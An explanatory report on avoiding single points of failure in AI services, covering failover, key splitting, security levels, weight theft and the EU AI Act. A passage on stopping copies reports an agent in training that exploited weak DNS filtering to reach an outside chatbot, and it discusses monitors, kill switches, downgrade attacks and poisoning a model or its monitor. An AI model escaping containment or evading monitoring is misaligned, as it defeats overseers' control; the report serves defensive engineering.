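Suppose two providers fail independently and each is available 99.5% of the time, the figure that Anthropic published for its API in September. A company using only one of them would have about 44 hours of downtime a year. Adding the second provider and a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time would reduce this to about nine hours, nearly all of it due to the gateway. If the gateway were also available only 99.5% of the time, downtime would return to about 44 hours, and the company would be paying two providers.

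Microsoft runs comparable systems in front of its own AI models, and one of them failed on 29 May 2026, the same day as the cooling failure. The service, which balances requests for Azure OpenAI, ran short of memory, and customers in several regions had errors. Microsoft Azure lists this as a separate incident. Engineers disabled the faulty component and service began to recover, but two hours later a surge of retries from another Microsoft system overloaded the balancing service again. Microsoft had not limited the request rate of this trusted internal system strictly enough.

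Health checks can make an outage longer. A September entry in Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a service in the Sweden Central region that looks up account settings for each Azure OpenAI request. A software deployment emptied another system's caches at a busy hour, and traffic to the lookup service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Copies of the service ran out of network connections and could no longer reach their database. Without a database connection, they failed the health check and were restarted, which left more work for the remaining copies. The outage lasted almost six hours. Service recovered within 20 minutes after engineers removed the database requirement from the check.

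A day later, a health check that was too lenient disrupted network gateways that connect companies' own sites to Azure. These gateways run in redundant pairs, and an update restarts one member at a time. The check marked the first member as healthy before that member had loaded its configuration, so the update moved on to the second. Some pairs then had no working member until they fell back on saved configurations after about 30 minutes.

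A company can reduce these risks by running copies of its gateway in several zones and verifying their actual locations, which would have prevented the Apigee X failure in London. Each copy should keep its last working configuration. The most important applications can also have a route around the gateway to one provider. The gateway holds access keys for every provider, so anyone who broke into it could misuse all the accounts.

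### When many customers switch at once

A backup that works for one customer may not work for thousands at once. Suppose provider X handles 60 units of traffic, while provider Y handles 30 and has capacity for 36. Y can take over 6 units, or a tenth of X's traffic. If half of X's traffic switches automatically, Y faces 60 units of demand, and its own customers lose service along with those arriving from X. In London, the surviving zones had this problem even though one company managed the whole region and had designed it to withstand the loss of a zone.

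Automatic switching makes the surge steeper, because gateways with similar settings react within seconds of one another. Gateways can move traffic in steps and wait longer between retries, but this does little for a single customer unless others do the same. Customers can also decide in advance which work is urgent. A hospital's triage tool might switch at once while overnight document summaries wait.

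Reserved capacity gives better protection. Some suppliers sell a guaranteed amount of processing, which the customer pays for whether or not it is used. Customers can also split ordinary traffic between two providers all the time. This keeps both accounts active and quickly reveals any prompt that works badly with one of the providers. But each provider must have room for the other's share, as in any active-active design.

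### What a second provider protects against

A second provider is most useful against faults confined to one company, such as a bad configuration, a failed login system or an overloaded control plane. Several replicas at one provider do not help with these. During the 3 September outages, customers who could switch to Gemini still had a working service. Afterwards, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses should plan for several models, fallback procedures and periods without AI.

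Switching between AI providers gives weaker protection against faults in shared infrastructure, which customers often can't see. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, points out that a business using an AI service takes on the risks of both the cloud supplier and the AI provider's own systems. Notebookcheck makes a similar argument about individual users, who are protected by having two subscriptions only if the services do not rely on the same equipment. A customer can ask each provider which suppliers and regions it uses, but the answer may change when the provider signs a new contract for computing capacity. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, for example, made it a customer of a direct competitor, so someone who had chosen Grok as a backup for Claude before May 2026 may have ended up with a less independent backup.

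Notebookcheck recommends keeping a small model on one's own hardware. Such a model gives weaker answers than the large cloud models, but it works without an internet connection. A company could run an open-weight model on a few of its own GPUs for essential tasks, though it would have to manage the power and maintenance itself. Some tasks may not need a model during an outage. For example, a customer-service system can queue messages for staff, provided they still know how to answer them.

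## Preventing one compromised person, key or component from defeating security

For security, removing single points of failure means that no one credential, insider, machine or software flaw should be enough to steal the model weights, alter the model or read users' conversations. Replicas and backup providers do not ensure this, because they do not stop a thief who holds a valid credential.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. When different parties hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*). They called this principle separation of privilege and credited Roger Needham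 with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973.

A fault tree shows how far this protection goes. Suppose a store of weights opens only when two administrators present their keys to a program that checks them. If K1 and K2 stand for the theft of each key, and F for a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the program, the tree is:

Weights stolen = (K1 AND K2) OR F

Adding the second key removes {K1} from the minimal cut sets, but {F} remains. Other security mechanisms also leave a part that the defender must trust, so engineers try to keep that part small and protect it with a different mechanism.

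### Two-person approval and separated duties

Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to confirm a sensitive command, such as copying the weights to another site, before it runs. This stops an insider acting alone or a thief with one stolen credential. The protection depends on the system that counts approvals, because an administrator who can edit its rules or create a false second account can run the command without a colleague's consent.

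Two people can also conspire, and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts guidance that suggests rotating approval duty among staff to make collusion harder. The guidance also advises organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person would be dangerous.

Separation of duties divides one job among several people. One engineer writes a change to the inference engine, another reviews it and a third releases it, so none of them alone can secretly alter every answer the model gives. Similarly, someone who can read the weights should not be able to edit the log of who has read them. Code review still relies on a trusted build system, which turns the reviewed code into a running program, because an attacker who controls that system can add code after the review.

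### Dividing a key among several people

A lock that needs two particular keys is less reliable than an ordinary one, because nobody can open it if either holder is ill or has lost their key. With k-of-n control, any k of the n holders can open the lock, even if the others are absent.

The usual way to divide a cryptographic key uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. For example, if the secret is 7, the curve could be y = 7 + 2x + x², and five holders could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three of them can work out the curve and find the secret, which is its value at x = 0. Two points are not enough, because many parabolas pass through them. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the secret.

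Suppose an attacker compromises each of five holders independently with a probability of 1%. The chance of compromising at least three is:

P = 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

In a 3-of-5 arrangement, an attacker must compromise at least three of the five key holders. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 100,000. If each holder is independently available 95% of the time, the chance of reaching at least three is 99.88%. The arrangement is therefore both safer and more reliable than relying on a single holder. Raising the threshold above three improves security further but reduces availability, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

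| Holders needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker has enough | Chance of reaching enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | Over 99.999% |
| 2 | About 1 in 1,000 | 99.997% |
| 3 | About 1 in 100,000 | 99.88% |
| 4 | About 1 in 20 million | 97.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 77.4% |

As with replicas, these figures assume independent failures. If all five holders keep their shares on the same model of security device, one flaw can expose every share. If a tenth of each holder's 1% risk comes from such a flaw (a β of 0.1), the attacker's chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than before. Buying from two suppliers would not solve the problem, because one would still supply at least three holders. With three suppliers, each serving at most two holders, the chance falls to about 1 in 16,000. The holders also need separate software and separate administrators, since a company that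 can install updates on all five devices could collect all five shares.

The machine that combines the shares must also be trusted, because it briefly holds the complete key. Some systems avoid this by having each holder compute part of a digital signature, so that nobody assembles the whole key. This method suits the key that approves new versions of a model. If every engine checks the signature before it loads the weights, an attacker who alters the stored file also needs three holders to sign the altered file.

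### Limiting what an intruder can reach and remove

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and permits only approved connections between them, so an intruder who takes over an office laptop has no direct route to the machines that hold the weights. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the innermost zones are Weight Enclaves, and only systems inside them can access the weights of the most capable models. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers try out new code in a larger surrounding network, which has no connection to the internet.

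Segmentation still relies on trusted boundary devices and a trusted control plane. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends isolating the networks that carry control-plane traffic and protecting the small controllers that operators use to manage each server remotely. It also finds that segmentation is less useful inside a training cluster, where accelerators exchange too much data for ordinary inspection.

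In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask for traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. An attacker who knows a flaw in one make still has to defeat the other. But if either device fails and blocks traffic, the link stops. Two devices that are each available 99.9% of the time give a link available only 99.8% of the time, and the draft does not specify how to add spares.

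A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights even if nobody notices the intruder. A thief could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights, or 8 trillion bits, in 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If hardware limits the link to one megabit per second, the copy takes about 93 days, but the link can still carry about 30,000 tokens of text every second at four bytes per token. The limiter has to be a physical device because an intruder with administrator's rights could change a software setting. The defender still has to trust that device and anyone who can carry a disk out of the building.

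The limit does little to protect small secrets. A user's conversation of 100,000 tokens would pass through the same link in about three seconds. Its usefulness also depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output, which is less true of a busy public service. A service that sends 10 million tokens a second would need a limit high enough to let a terabyte out in about seven hours.

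Experts interviewed by the research organisation RAND (2024) disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they were very useful and easy to introduce without restricting legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both views may be right about different systems, because an internal research cluster can often manage with a narrow link but a public service needs a wide one. Operators can reduce the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending only summaries of results.

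### Confidential computing

Encryption in storage and on the network does not protect data from someone who controls the machine that computes with it, since an engine normally has to decrypt the weights and prompts first. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a part of the hardware that the machine's own operating system can't read. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware proves what code it is running:

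1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. As the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware and other code it loads.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints with its secret key.
4. The provider's key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
5. If they match, the service sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this chip can open.

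Confidential computing stops an intruder on the host machine, or a cloud supplier's administrator, from reading model weights and conversations. It still relies on trusting the chip maker, the key service and the approved program. Attestation shows which program is running, but the program may still contain a flaw.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next strategic step in protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators can't enforce memory isolation and code checks by themselves and rely on a protected area of the machine's main processor. Commercial manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

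An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining permitted operations into a sequence. The draft standard suggests firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. Another option is to merge small operations into larger ones that engineers have checked as a whole. It is not yet known whether either method is practical for training and research.

### One flaw in everyone's software

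All these mechanisms run on software, much of it used by many companies. A flaw in a widely used program can therefore be a single point of failure for the security of several organisations at once, even if they share no supplier or employee.

A container packages a program with its files and separates it from other programs on the machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that allowed a malicious container to take full control of the machine it ran on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10.

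The flaw was most dangerous in cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, because one malicious customer could have stolen or altered the models and data of everyone else on the same machine. Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported it on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

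An AI provider that ran only its own containers was less exposed than a shared cloud, where the flaw alone could be enough for an attack. An attacker first had to get a malicious container onto the provider's machines, for example by tampering with the store it downloaded containers from.

Splitting work between two clouds would not necessarily have helped, because the flaw affected customers whichever cloud they used (Atlantic Council, 2026). Separately developed clouds often contain the same open-source parts, and no organisation systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud exists in the others. Wiz, which had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as running each customer's work in its own virtual machine.

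LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to several AI providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. On a gateway, these secrets could include the access keys for every provider it connects to.

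LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it used in its build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and apparently used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The credentials let them upload packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. LiteLLM found no malicious changes in its source code, so a review of that code would not have revealed the attack. The maintainer's account was a single point of failure for the security of everyone who installed the new versions.

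The number of victims is uncertain. LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) says more than five hours. At about 3.4 million downloads a day, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in the shorter period and about 760,000 in the longer one. Both figures are rough upper limits on the number of victims, because many downloads would have been of older versions or repeats by the same user.

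Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs, a practice called pinning. LiteLLM has since replaced the maintainer's credentials, rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and begun signing its container images. It signs them all with the same key, which makes that key a good candidate for k-of-n control.

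Operators had to update the NVIDIA toolkit quickly, but those who installed the newest LiteLLM version automatically were the ones at risk. An operator can handle both cases by pinning every version and testing each update in an environment that holds no real credentials. Urgent security fixes can go through the same test with a shorter wait.

### RAND's security levels

The number of these mechanisms a provider needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

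| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Multiparty approval, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
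| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND applies the principle of avoiding single points of failure by layering defenses. From SL3 upwards, defenders have to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or knows an unreported flaw. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past each layer, eight independent layers let through 1 attempt in 256. But if one administrator's account can switch off six of them, an attacker with an even chance of stealing that account has to get past only the account and the two remaining layers, and 1 attempt in 8 succeeds.

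The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels, SL1 and SL2, but differed widely about what would stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

### The SL5 Standard

The draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose participants include security staff from AI companies. The draft adds requirements to a NIST catalogue of security controls, and this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that AI companies will otherwise probably automate AI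 research before they reach SL5.

The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, as well as the infrastructure of a state. RAND's levels deal only with theft of the weights, whereas the standard also covers tampering, loss of service and the theft of research. It applies the no-SPOF principle to several kinds of dependency:

- Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest of five internal clearances.
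- Two people with that clearance must be present whenever staff enter the protected areas without an escort.
- Companies should use several suppliers for critical components where they can, and take other precautions where the market offers too few.

The supplier requirement is hard to meet for accelerators, since few companies make them. Security features also have to be designed into a chip from the start, so an AI company must negotiate them years before it buys the chips. Until the company has a real choice of suppliers, the security of the whole system still depends on trusting the chip maker.

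Inspection is another weak point because the company's own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings. The draft leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance. It also expresses doubt that private background checks are thorough enough against foreign intelligence services, and suggests that companies may need government help.

Tampering may be harder to prevent than theft. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that a company can tightly restrict outgoing data but has to bring in large amounts of data for training. It argues that an attacker could use this incoming data to corrupt a model, or the monitor that watches it, without removing anything. The standard requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it before use, but acknowledges that current screening methods cannot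 stop a sophisticated attacker.

The draft also does not explain how to run a public chatbot at SL5. The network it describes has no outside connections and serves a company's internal development and research. RAND also called for more research into how to serve a model to the public under SL5. A company might therefore keep its strongest research models at SL5 and serve others to customers under weaker protection. Every copy outside the enclaves is another possible target.

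### Cost and research speed

The main objection to such measures is that they slow research. The Apollo Research member expects long waits for approval, limits on which experiments staff can run and less discussion between teams. Safety research may suffer most, because much of it requires wide access to the newest models. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, often requires exporting large amounts of data that could reveal the weights. The essay nevertheless supports strict security for dangerous models and calls the delay "a minimal price to pay".

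The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. A simple calculation supports the stricter view. Suppose any two authorised people can approve a copy, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of compromising each person. With 20 authorised people, the chance that the attacker controls at least two is 1.7%. With 200, it is about 60%. Two-person approval is therefore much weaker in a large group, unless the rules limit which pairs can approve a request.

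In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that few people need direct access to a model's weights, since most researchers can use the model through an interface that returns answers but never the weights. He accepts that a company could not tolerate a 50% slowdown while its competitors continued at full speed, and that requiring government clearances would exclude many essential foreign staff. But he argues that protecting the weights is more realistic than protecting every research idea, because the weights are too large to memorise or mention in conversation.

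The SL5 draft similarly allows rapid experiments outside the enclaves and applies the strictest rules only to systems that touch the weights. This would help researchers who need only a model's answers. Interpretability researchers would gain less because they work inside the enclaves, where the draft forbids interactive coding. None of these arguments includes a measurement of how much research would slow down, so a trial with one research team would be more informative than further estimates.

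Competition makes the cost of strong security harder to accept. AI Lab Watch examined the published safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they planned for only about SL3 or SL4 for powerful models, although Anthropic also aimed to stop state attackers in the longer term. It argues that a company adopting SL5 alone would fall behind, so strong security requires coordination between companies. Brundage proposes that governments and companies share some of the cost by funding confidential computing and publishing secure interface designs that every developer can use.

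## When redundancy makes a service less secure

Another copy of a model helps users reach the service, but it also gives a thief another place to steal from. The fault trees for outage and theft show why. For three sites that can each carry the whole load, they are:

Service fails = F1 AND F2 AND F3

Weights stolen = T1 OR T2 OR T3

If three sites each hold a copy of the model's weights, users lose the service only when all three fail, but a thief can steal the weights from any one of them. Adding a fourth site would therefore make an outage less likely and a theft more likely.

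### How much each copy adds to the risk of theft

If an attacker has a probability p of stealing the weights from each of n copies, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 3% for three copies and 9.6% for ten. A copy here means a place with its own entrances, staff and credentials, so a hundred replicas in one cluster behind the same controls are closer to one copy than to a hundred.

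The formula overstates the risk if the sites share weaknesses. Suppose half of each site's 1% risk of theft comes from a flaw in software that all ten sites run. The thefts then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one falls to about 5.4%. But shared flaws also make an outage of every site more likely. They let an attacker who gets into one site get into all of them, which matters a great deal if the attacker wants to alter the model.

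In other cases the formula understates the risk. An attacker who fails at one site may learn something useful for the next. New sites also need new network links, key transfers and staff, which can make the existing sites easier to attack. Sites are rarely equally secure. If nine sites each have a 1% risk of theft and a hastily built tenth has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft is 17.8%.

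### Few guarded sites or many

RAND warns that an extra, less secure copy of a model's weights can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. At RAND's security level 2 (SL2), researchers can still copy the weights to other servers inside the company. From SL3 upwards, the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and employees can't create more. The company can then concentrate its guards, inspections and best engineers on those locations. Weights suit this approach because a company can centralise them on secured servers, as RAND noted in July 2026.

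The power and cooling failures in London and West US 2 are part of the case for using many sites. A fire at a single site could also destroy the only copy of a model, and with it the investment in training. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An encrypted backup in a distant vault would prevent this loss without a second connected site, but users would have to wait while the provider found somewhere to run the model.

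The draft SL5 Standard allows several Weight Enclaves at different facilities but forbids direct network connections between them. Thiergart and colleagues require staff to carry any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit on encrypted physical media, so a new model would reach each site by courier. Failover would also be slower for long conversations. At one megabit per second, the 33 GB cache of a 100,000-token conversation would take about three days to leave the enclave, so another site would have to recompute it from the text. The draft does not settle whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against a state attacker.

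### When a security check is down

A check that fails open lets requests through when it is unavailable, and one that fails closed refuses them. A safety filter with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, the model runs unfiltered if the filter fails open, and users have no service if it fails closed.

Failing open is defensible when dangerous requests are rare and the filter fails by accident. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests an hour and its filter would block one in 100,000. Failing closed for an hour stops 100 dangerous requests and almost 10 million harmless ones, some of which may come from hospitals or emergency services. But if an attacker can overload the filter, failing open lets them switch off the protection with a simple denial-of-service attack, and they will have dangerous requests ready to send.

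The case for failing open is weaker for a login check, because strangers could then read other people's conversations. The provider can instead keep accepting login tokens that it signed before the fault. A stolen token may then keep working until it expires, even if the provider has cancelled it. Shorter token lifetimes limit the damage but force users to log in again sooner.

Giving the check a spare reduces the conflict, since it cuts both the unfiltered hours and the lost hours. The spare can take a lot of computing power when the check is another AI model. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring in August 2026 used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. A complete second set of monitors running all the time would use about as much again. Under the company's fail-closed rule for staff, a team that can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false is expected to pause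 the activity.

### Falling back to weaker safeguards

When a model or region fails, the quickest replacement may have weaker protection. An older model may lack the latest filter, and a spare region may have accelerators without confidential computing. A customer's gateway may switch to a provider that doesn't apply the customer's rules about personal data.

When the main model fails, falling back to a smaller one with less filtering is sometimes justified. A small model that can't give useful help with a weapon needs less filtering than a large one, and most people would rather have a simpler answer than none. But attackers can trigger the fallback by making the main model fail, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. The service is therefore only as secure as the weakest path an attacker can force it to use.

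Safeguards also depend on where a model runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training the company relies more on isolation and monitoring, and once the model is widely used it relies more on the model's alignment and system-level controls. A research cluster with idle GPUs is therefore a poor backup for a public service, even if it can load the same weights. Its protections depend on the model having little access to the outside world, and public use removes that condition.

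### Emergency access

Engineers sometimes need to bypass the normal way of accessing a system, as in December 2024, when OpenAI's control plane was too overloaded to process its engineers' commands. An emergency account can shorten such an outage by hours. Two-person approval can also delay a repair by hours if the only colleague who can approve it is asleep.

But an account that bypasses every control is a single point of failure for security. An attacker may cause an outage, hoping staff will use the account on a machine the attacker is watching. At SL5, RAND accepts the loss of availability instead. Under its benchmark, there can be no alternative way to recover keys, and staff can't connect outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault. If the keys are lost, the copies they protect are lost too. Dividing the key among several holders makes this less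 likely, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs access within minutes.

An emergency account with narrower permissions can preserve much of the speed. It might let one engineer stop a service, divert traffic or return to an earlier signed version, but not read the weights or install new code. It can expire after an hour and alert other staff as soon as someone uses it. Restarting the service can still require two people. One dishonest or mistaken engineer could still cause an outage, but that is usually easier to reverse than theft of the weights.

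### Stopping every copy

Redundancy also makes a model harder to stop on purpose. If a provider sends a stop command to 200 engines, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of receiving it, there is an 18% chance that at least one engine misses it. The load balancer may then send that engine all the remaining work, because it is the only one still responding.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 showed how slow a manual stop can be. An agent in training exploited weak filtering of domain-name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and they ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

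On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Each job gets an ID when it starts and includes it in every request to a model. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. The order therefore applies to every engine and model the job uses. An engine doesn't need to receive a stop command, because it can't continue for long without permission.

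OpenAI put this check in the engines because nearly all research inference passes through a few standard ones, whereas researchers write and change the code of their own experiments. It also searches continuously for engines started without the check, whether by accident or on purpose.

The 35 seconds come from a cache of recent permissions, which Control Room needs to handle the volume of requests. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At 100 tokens a second each, a thousand agents could produce 3.5 million tokens in 35 seconds. The time before anyone orders a stop may matter more, since in September it took hours. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that the research process may continue after it loses access to the model, so a program that an agent has already launched might need a separate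 command to stop it.

Automatic failover can undo a stop. If an operator halts an engine, a program such as Kubernetes may treat it as crashed and start a replacement. The control plane therefore has to record that the stop was deliberate, and every failover program has to check that record before it acts. With Control Room, a replacement engine would also refuse the stopped job. But if a scheduler resubmitted the job under a new number, the stop would no longer apply, so the service that issues the numbers also has to recognise stopped work.

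Lifting a stop can also disrupt service. In an earlier incident at OpenAI, a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, while other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and removed several inference engines from service, which disrupted many models for about 30 minutes. After a pause, automation should discard the queued changes and recalculate them from the current state.

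### Is the stop system a single point of failure?

Control Room is, by design, a SPOF for the availability of OpenAI's research inference. If the service fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. Running several copies of Control Room makes this less likely, but a bad update could still disable them all. Nine hours of downtime a year, as in the filter example, would do little harm to experiments, which can usually wait. It would be harder to accept in a public service, where OpenAI uses other tools to withdraw models.

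An attacker who switched Control Room off would cause only an outage, but one who could alter its records could restore permission to a stopped job or halt every experiment in the company. Control of the system would not by itself reveal the weights. A job that escaped the stop order would still face OpenAI's other barriers around its research models, including virtual machines and a network with no live internet access.

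A separate way to stop the machines would reduce dependence on Control Room. In a talk reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in the hardware of AI clusters, because much safety software assumes the hardware will behave correctly. If two independent stop systems each fail 1% of the time, both fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But if each also stops work by mistake once a year, there will be two mistaken stops a year instead of one.

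### Copies that are harder to misuse

Providers can reduce the conflict by making most copies useless to a thief. If ten sites store encrypted weights but only two hold the keys and run the model, n in the theft formula is closer to two than to ten, and the risk falls from 9.6% to about 2%. The provider still has to protect the two running sites, and a standby site can't start during a failover without the key service. Losing the keys would make all ten copies unusable.

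If the key service requires attestation before it releases a key, a thief can't decrypt the weights on stolen disks or load them into an altered engine at a neglected site. But attestation can also block a legitimate recovery if engineers update the standby's firmware and forget to add the new version to the approved list, because the machine then won't receive its key. The weights are still readable inside the accelerator, so Thiergart and colleagues want chips to detect physical tampering. They suggest that the chips might respond by erasing their secrets, in which case an attempted theft would cause an outage.

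An attacker gains nothing by forcing a downgrade if every fallback path has equal safeguards. To check that they are equal, the provider can send the same prohibited requests through each path and compare the results. It can remove a path from the failover list if its filter is missing. But a filter that works well with one model may miss dangerous answers that another model phrases differently. If every path uses the same filter, a method of evading it on one path also works on the others.

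When no equally safe path is available, the provider can reduce the service. It might let users read old conversations but not start new ones, turn off an agent's ability to send payments, or queue requests. Staff need to choose these limits in advance, since few people judge well during an outage which protections they can spare. Some users will still lose the function they need, and an attacker can still cause that loss.

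### One site or three

This example shows how the choice of sites affects outage, theft and tampering. Suppose each site is unavailable 1% of the time, and each year an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing the weights there and a 1% chance of altering the model there. A tenth of each risk comes from a cause that affects every site at once, such as a bad release or a flaw in shared software. In the three-site design, any two sites can carry the peak load.

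The three-site service falls short when a shared cause strikes or when two sites fail independently:

U ≈ 0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)² ≈ 0.124%

That is about 11 hours a year, compared with 88 for one site. The chance of at least one theft is:

P = 1 − 0.999 × 0.991³ ≈ 2.8%

A variant keeps only encrypted weights at the third site until one of the others fails. If a failure lasts 22 hours, as one did in West US 2, and the standby takes an hour to get its keys and load the model, the service falls short for about seven more hours a year.

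| Loss | One site | Three running sites | Two running sites and an encrypted standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a year without full service | 88 | 11 | 18 |
| Yearly chance of theft | 1% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Yearly chance that some users get altered answers | 1% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Yearly chance that all users get altered answers | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Tampering has two rows because extra sites make a small attack more likely and a complete one less likely. Separate sites also help engineers detect tampering by comparing the digital fingerprints of the weights at each site. This advantage disappears if someone with one release credential can replace the model and the reference fingerprints everywhere.

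Three running sites could match the single site's 1% risk of theft if the provider reduced the risk at each to about 0.36%. Reaching and maintaining that standard at all three is difficult when experienced security staff are scarce.

Otherwise the provider has to decide how much outage it would accept to avoid a theft. Compared with one site, three running sites prevent 77 hours of outage a year but add 1.8 percentage points to the risk of theft. Ignoring tampering and the cost of building the sites, three running sites are the better choice if a theft would do less harm than about six months of outage. With the encrypted standby, the break-even point rises to nearly eleven months. A theft may well do less harm than that if competitors will match the model within the year. But if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company,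 so a provider that counted only its own losses would run the model in too many places.

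## What the EU AI Act requires

The law can make a provider consider other people's losses as well as its own. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act has no general rule against single points of failure and mentions redundancy only in its rules for high-risk AI systems. The companies behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude fall mainly under its rules for general-purpose models instead.

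### Faults and attacks in high-risk systems

A high-risk system is one whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers, as well as safety components of transport networks and surgical robots. The classification depends on what the system is for, so a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because millions of people rely on it.

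Article 15(4) deals with accidental failures. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include a crashed database or an unavailable model. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the official wording, which says providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

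The word "may" in Article 15(4) makes redundancy optional, and a fail-safe plan doesn't have to keep the system running. DATUREX GmbH's *Recital 75*, a copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, describes such a plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation. If the only model behind a recruitment tool fails, the tool can therefore stop and pass the applications to staff. But a surgical robot that stopped mid-operation could injure the patient, so its provider might need a spare controller. Article 15(4) can require redundancy in practice when stopping is dangerous, but it sets no minimum availability.

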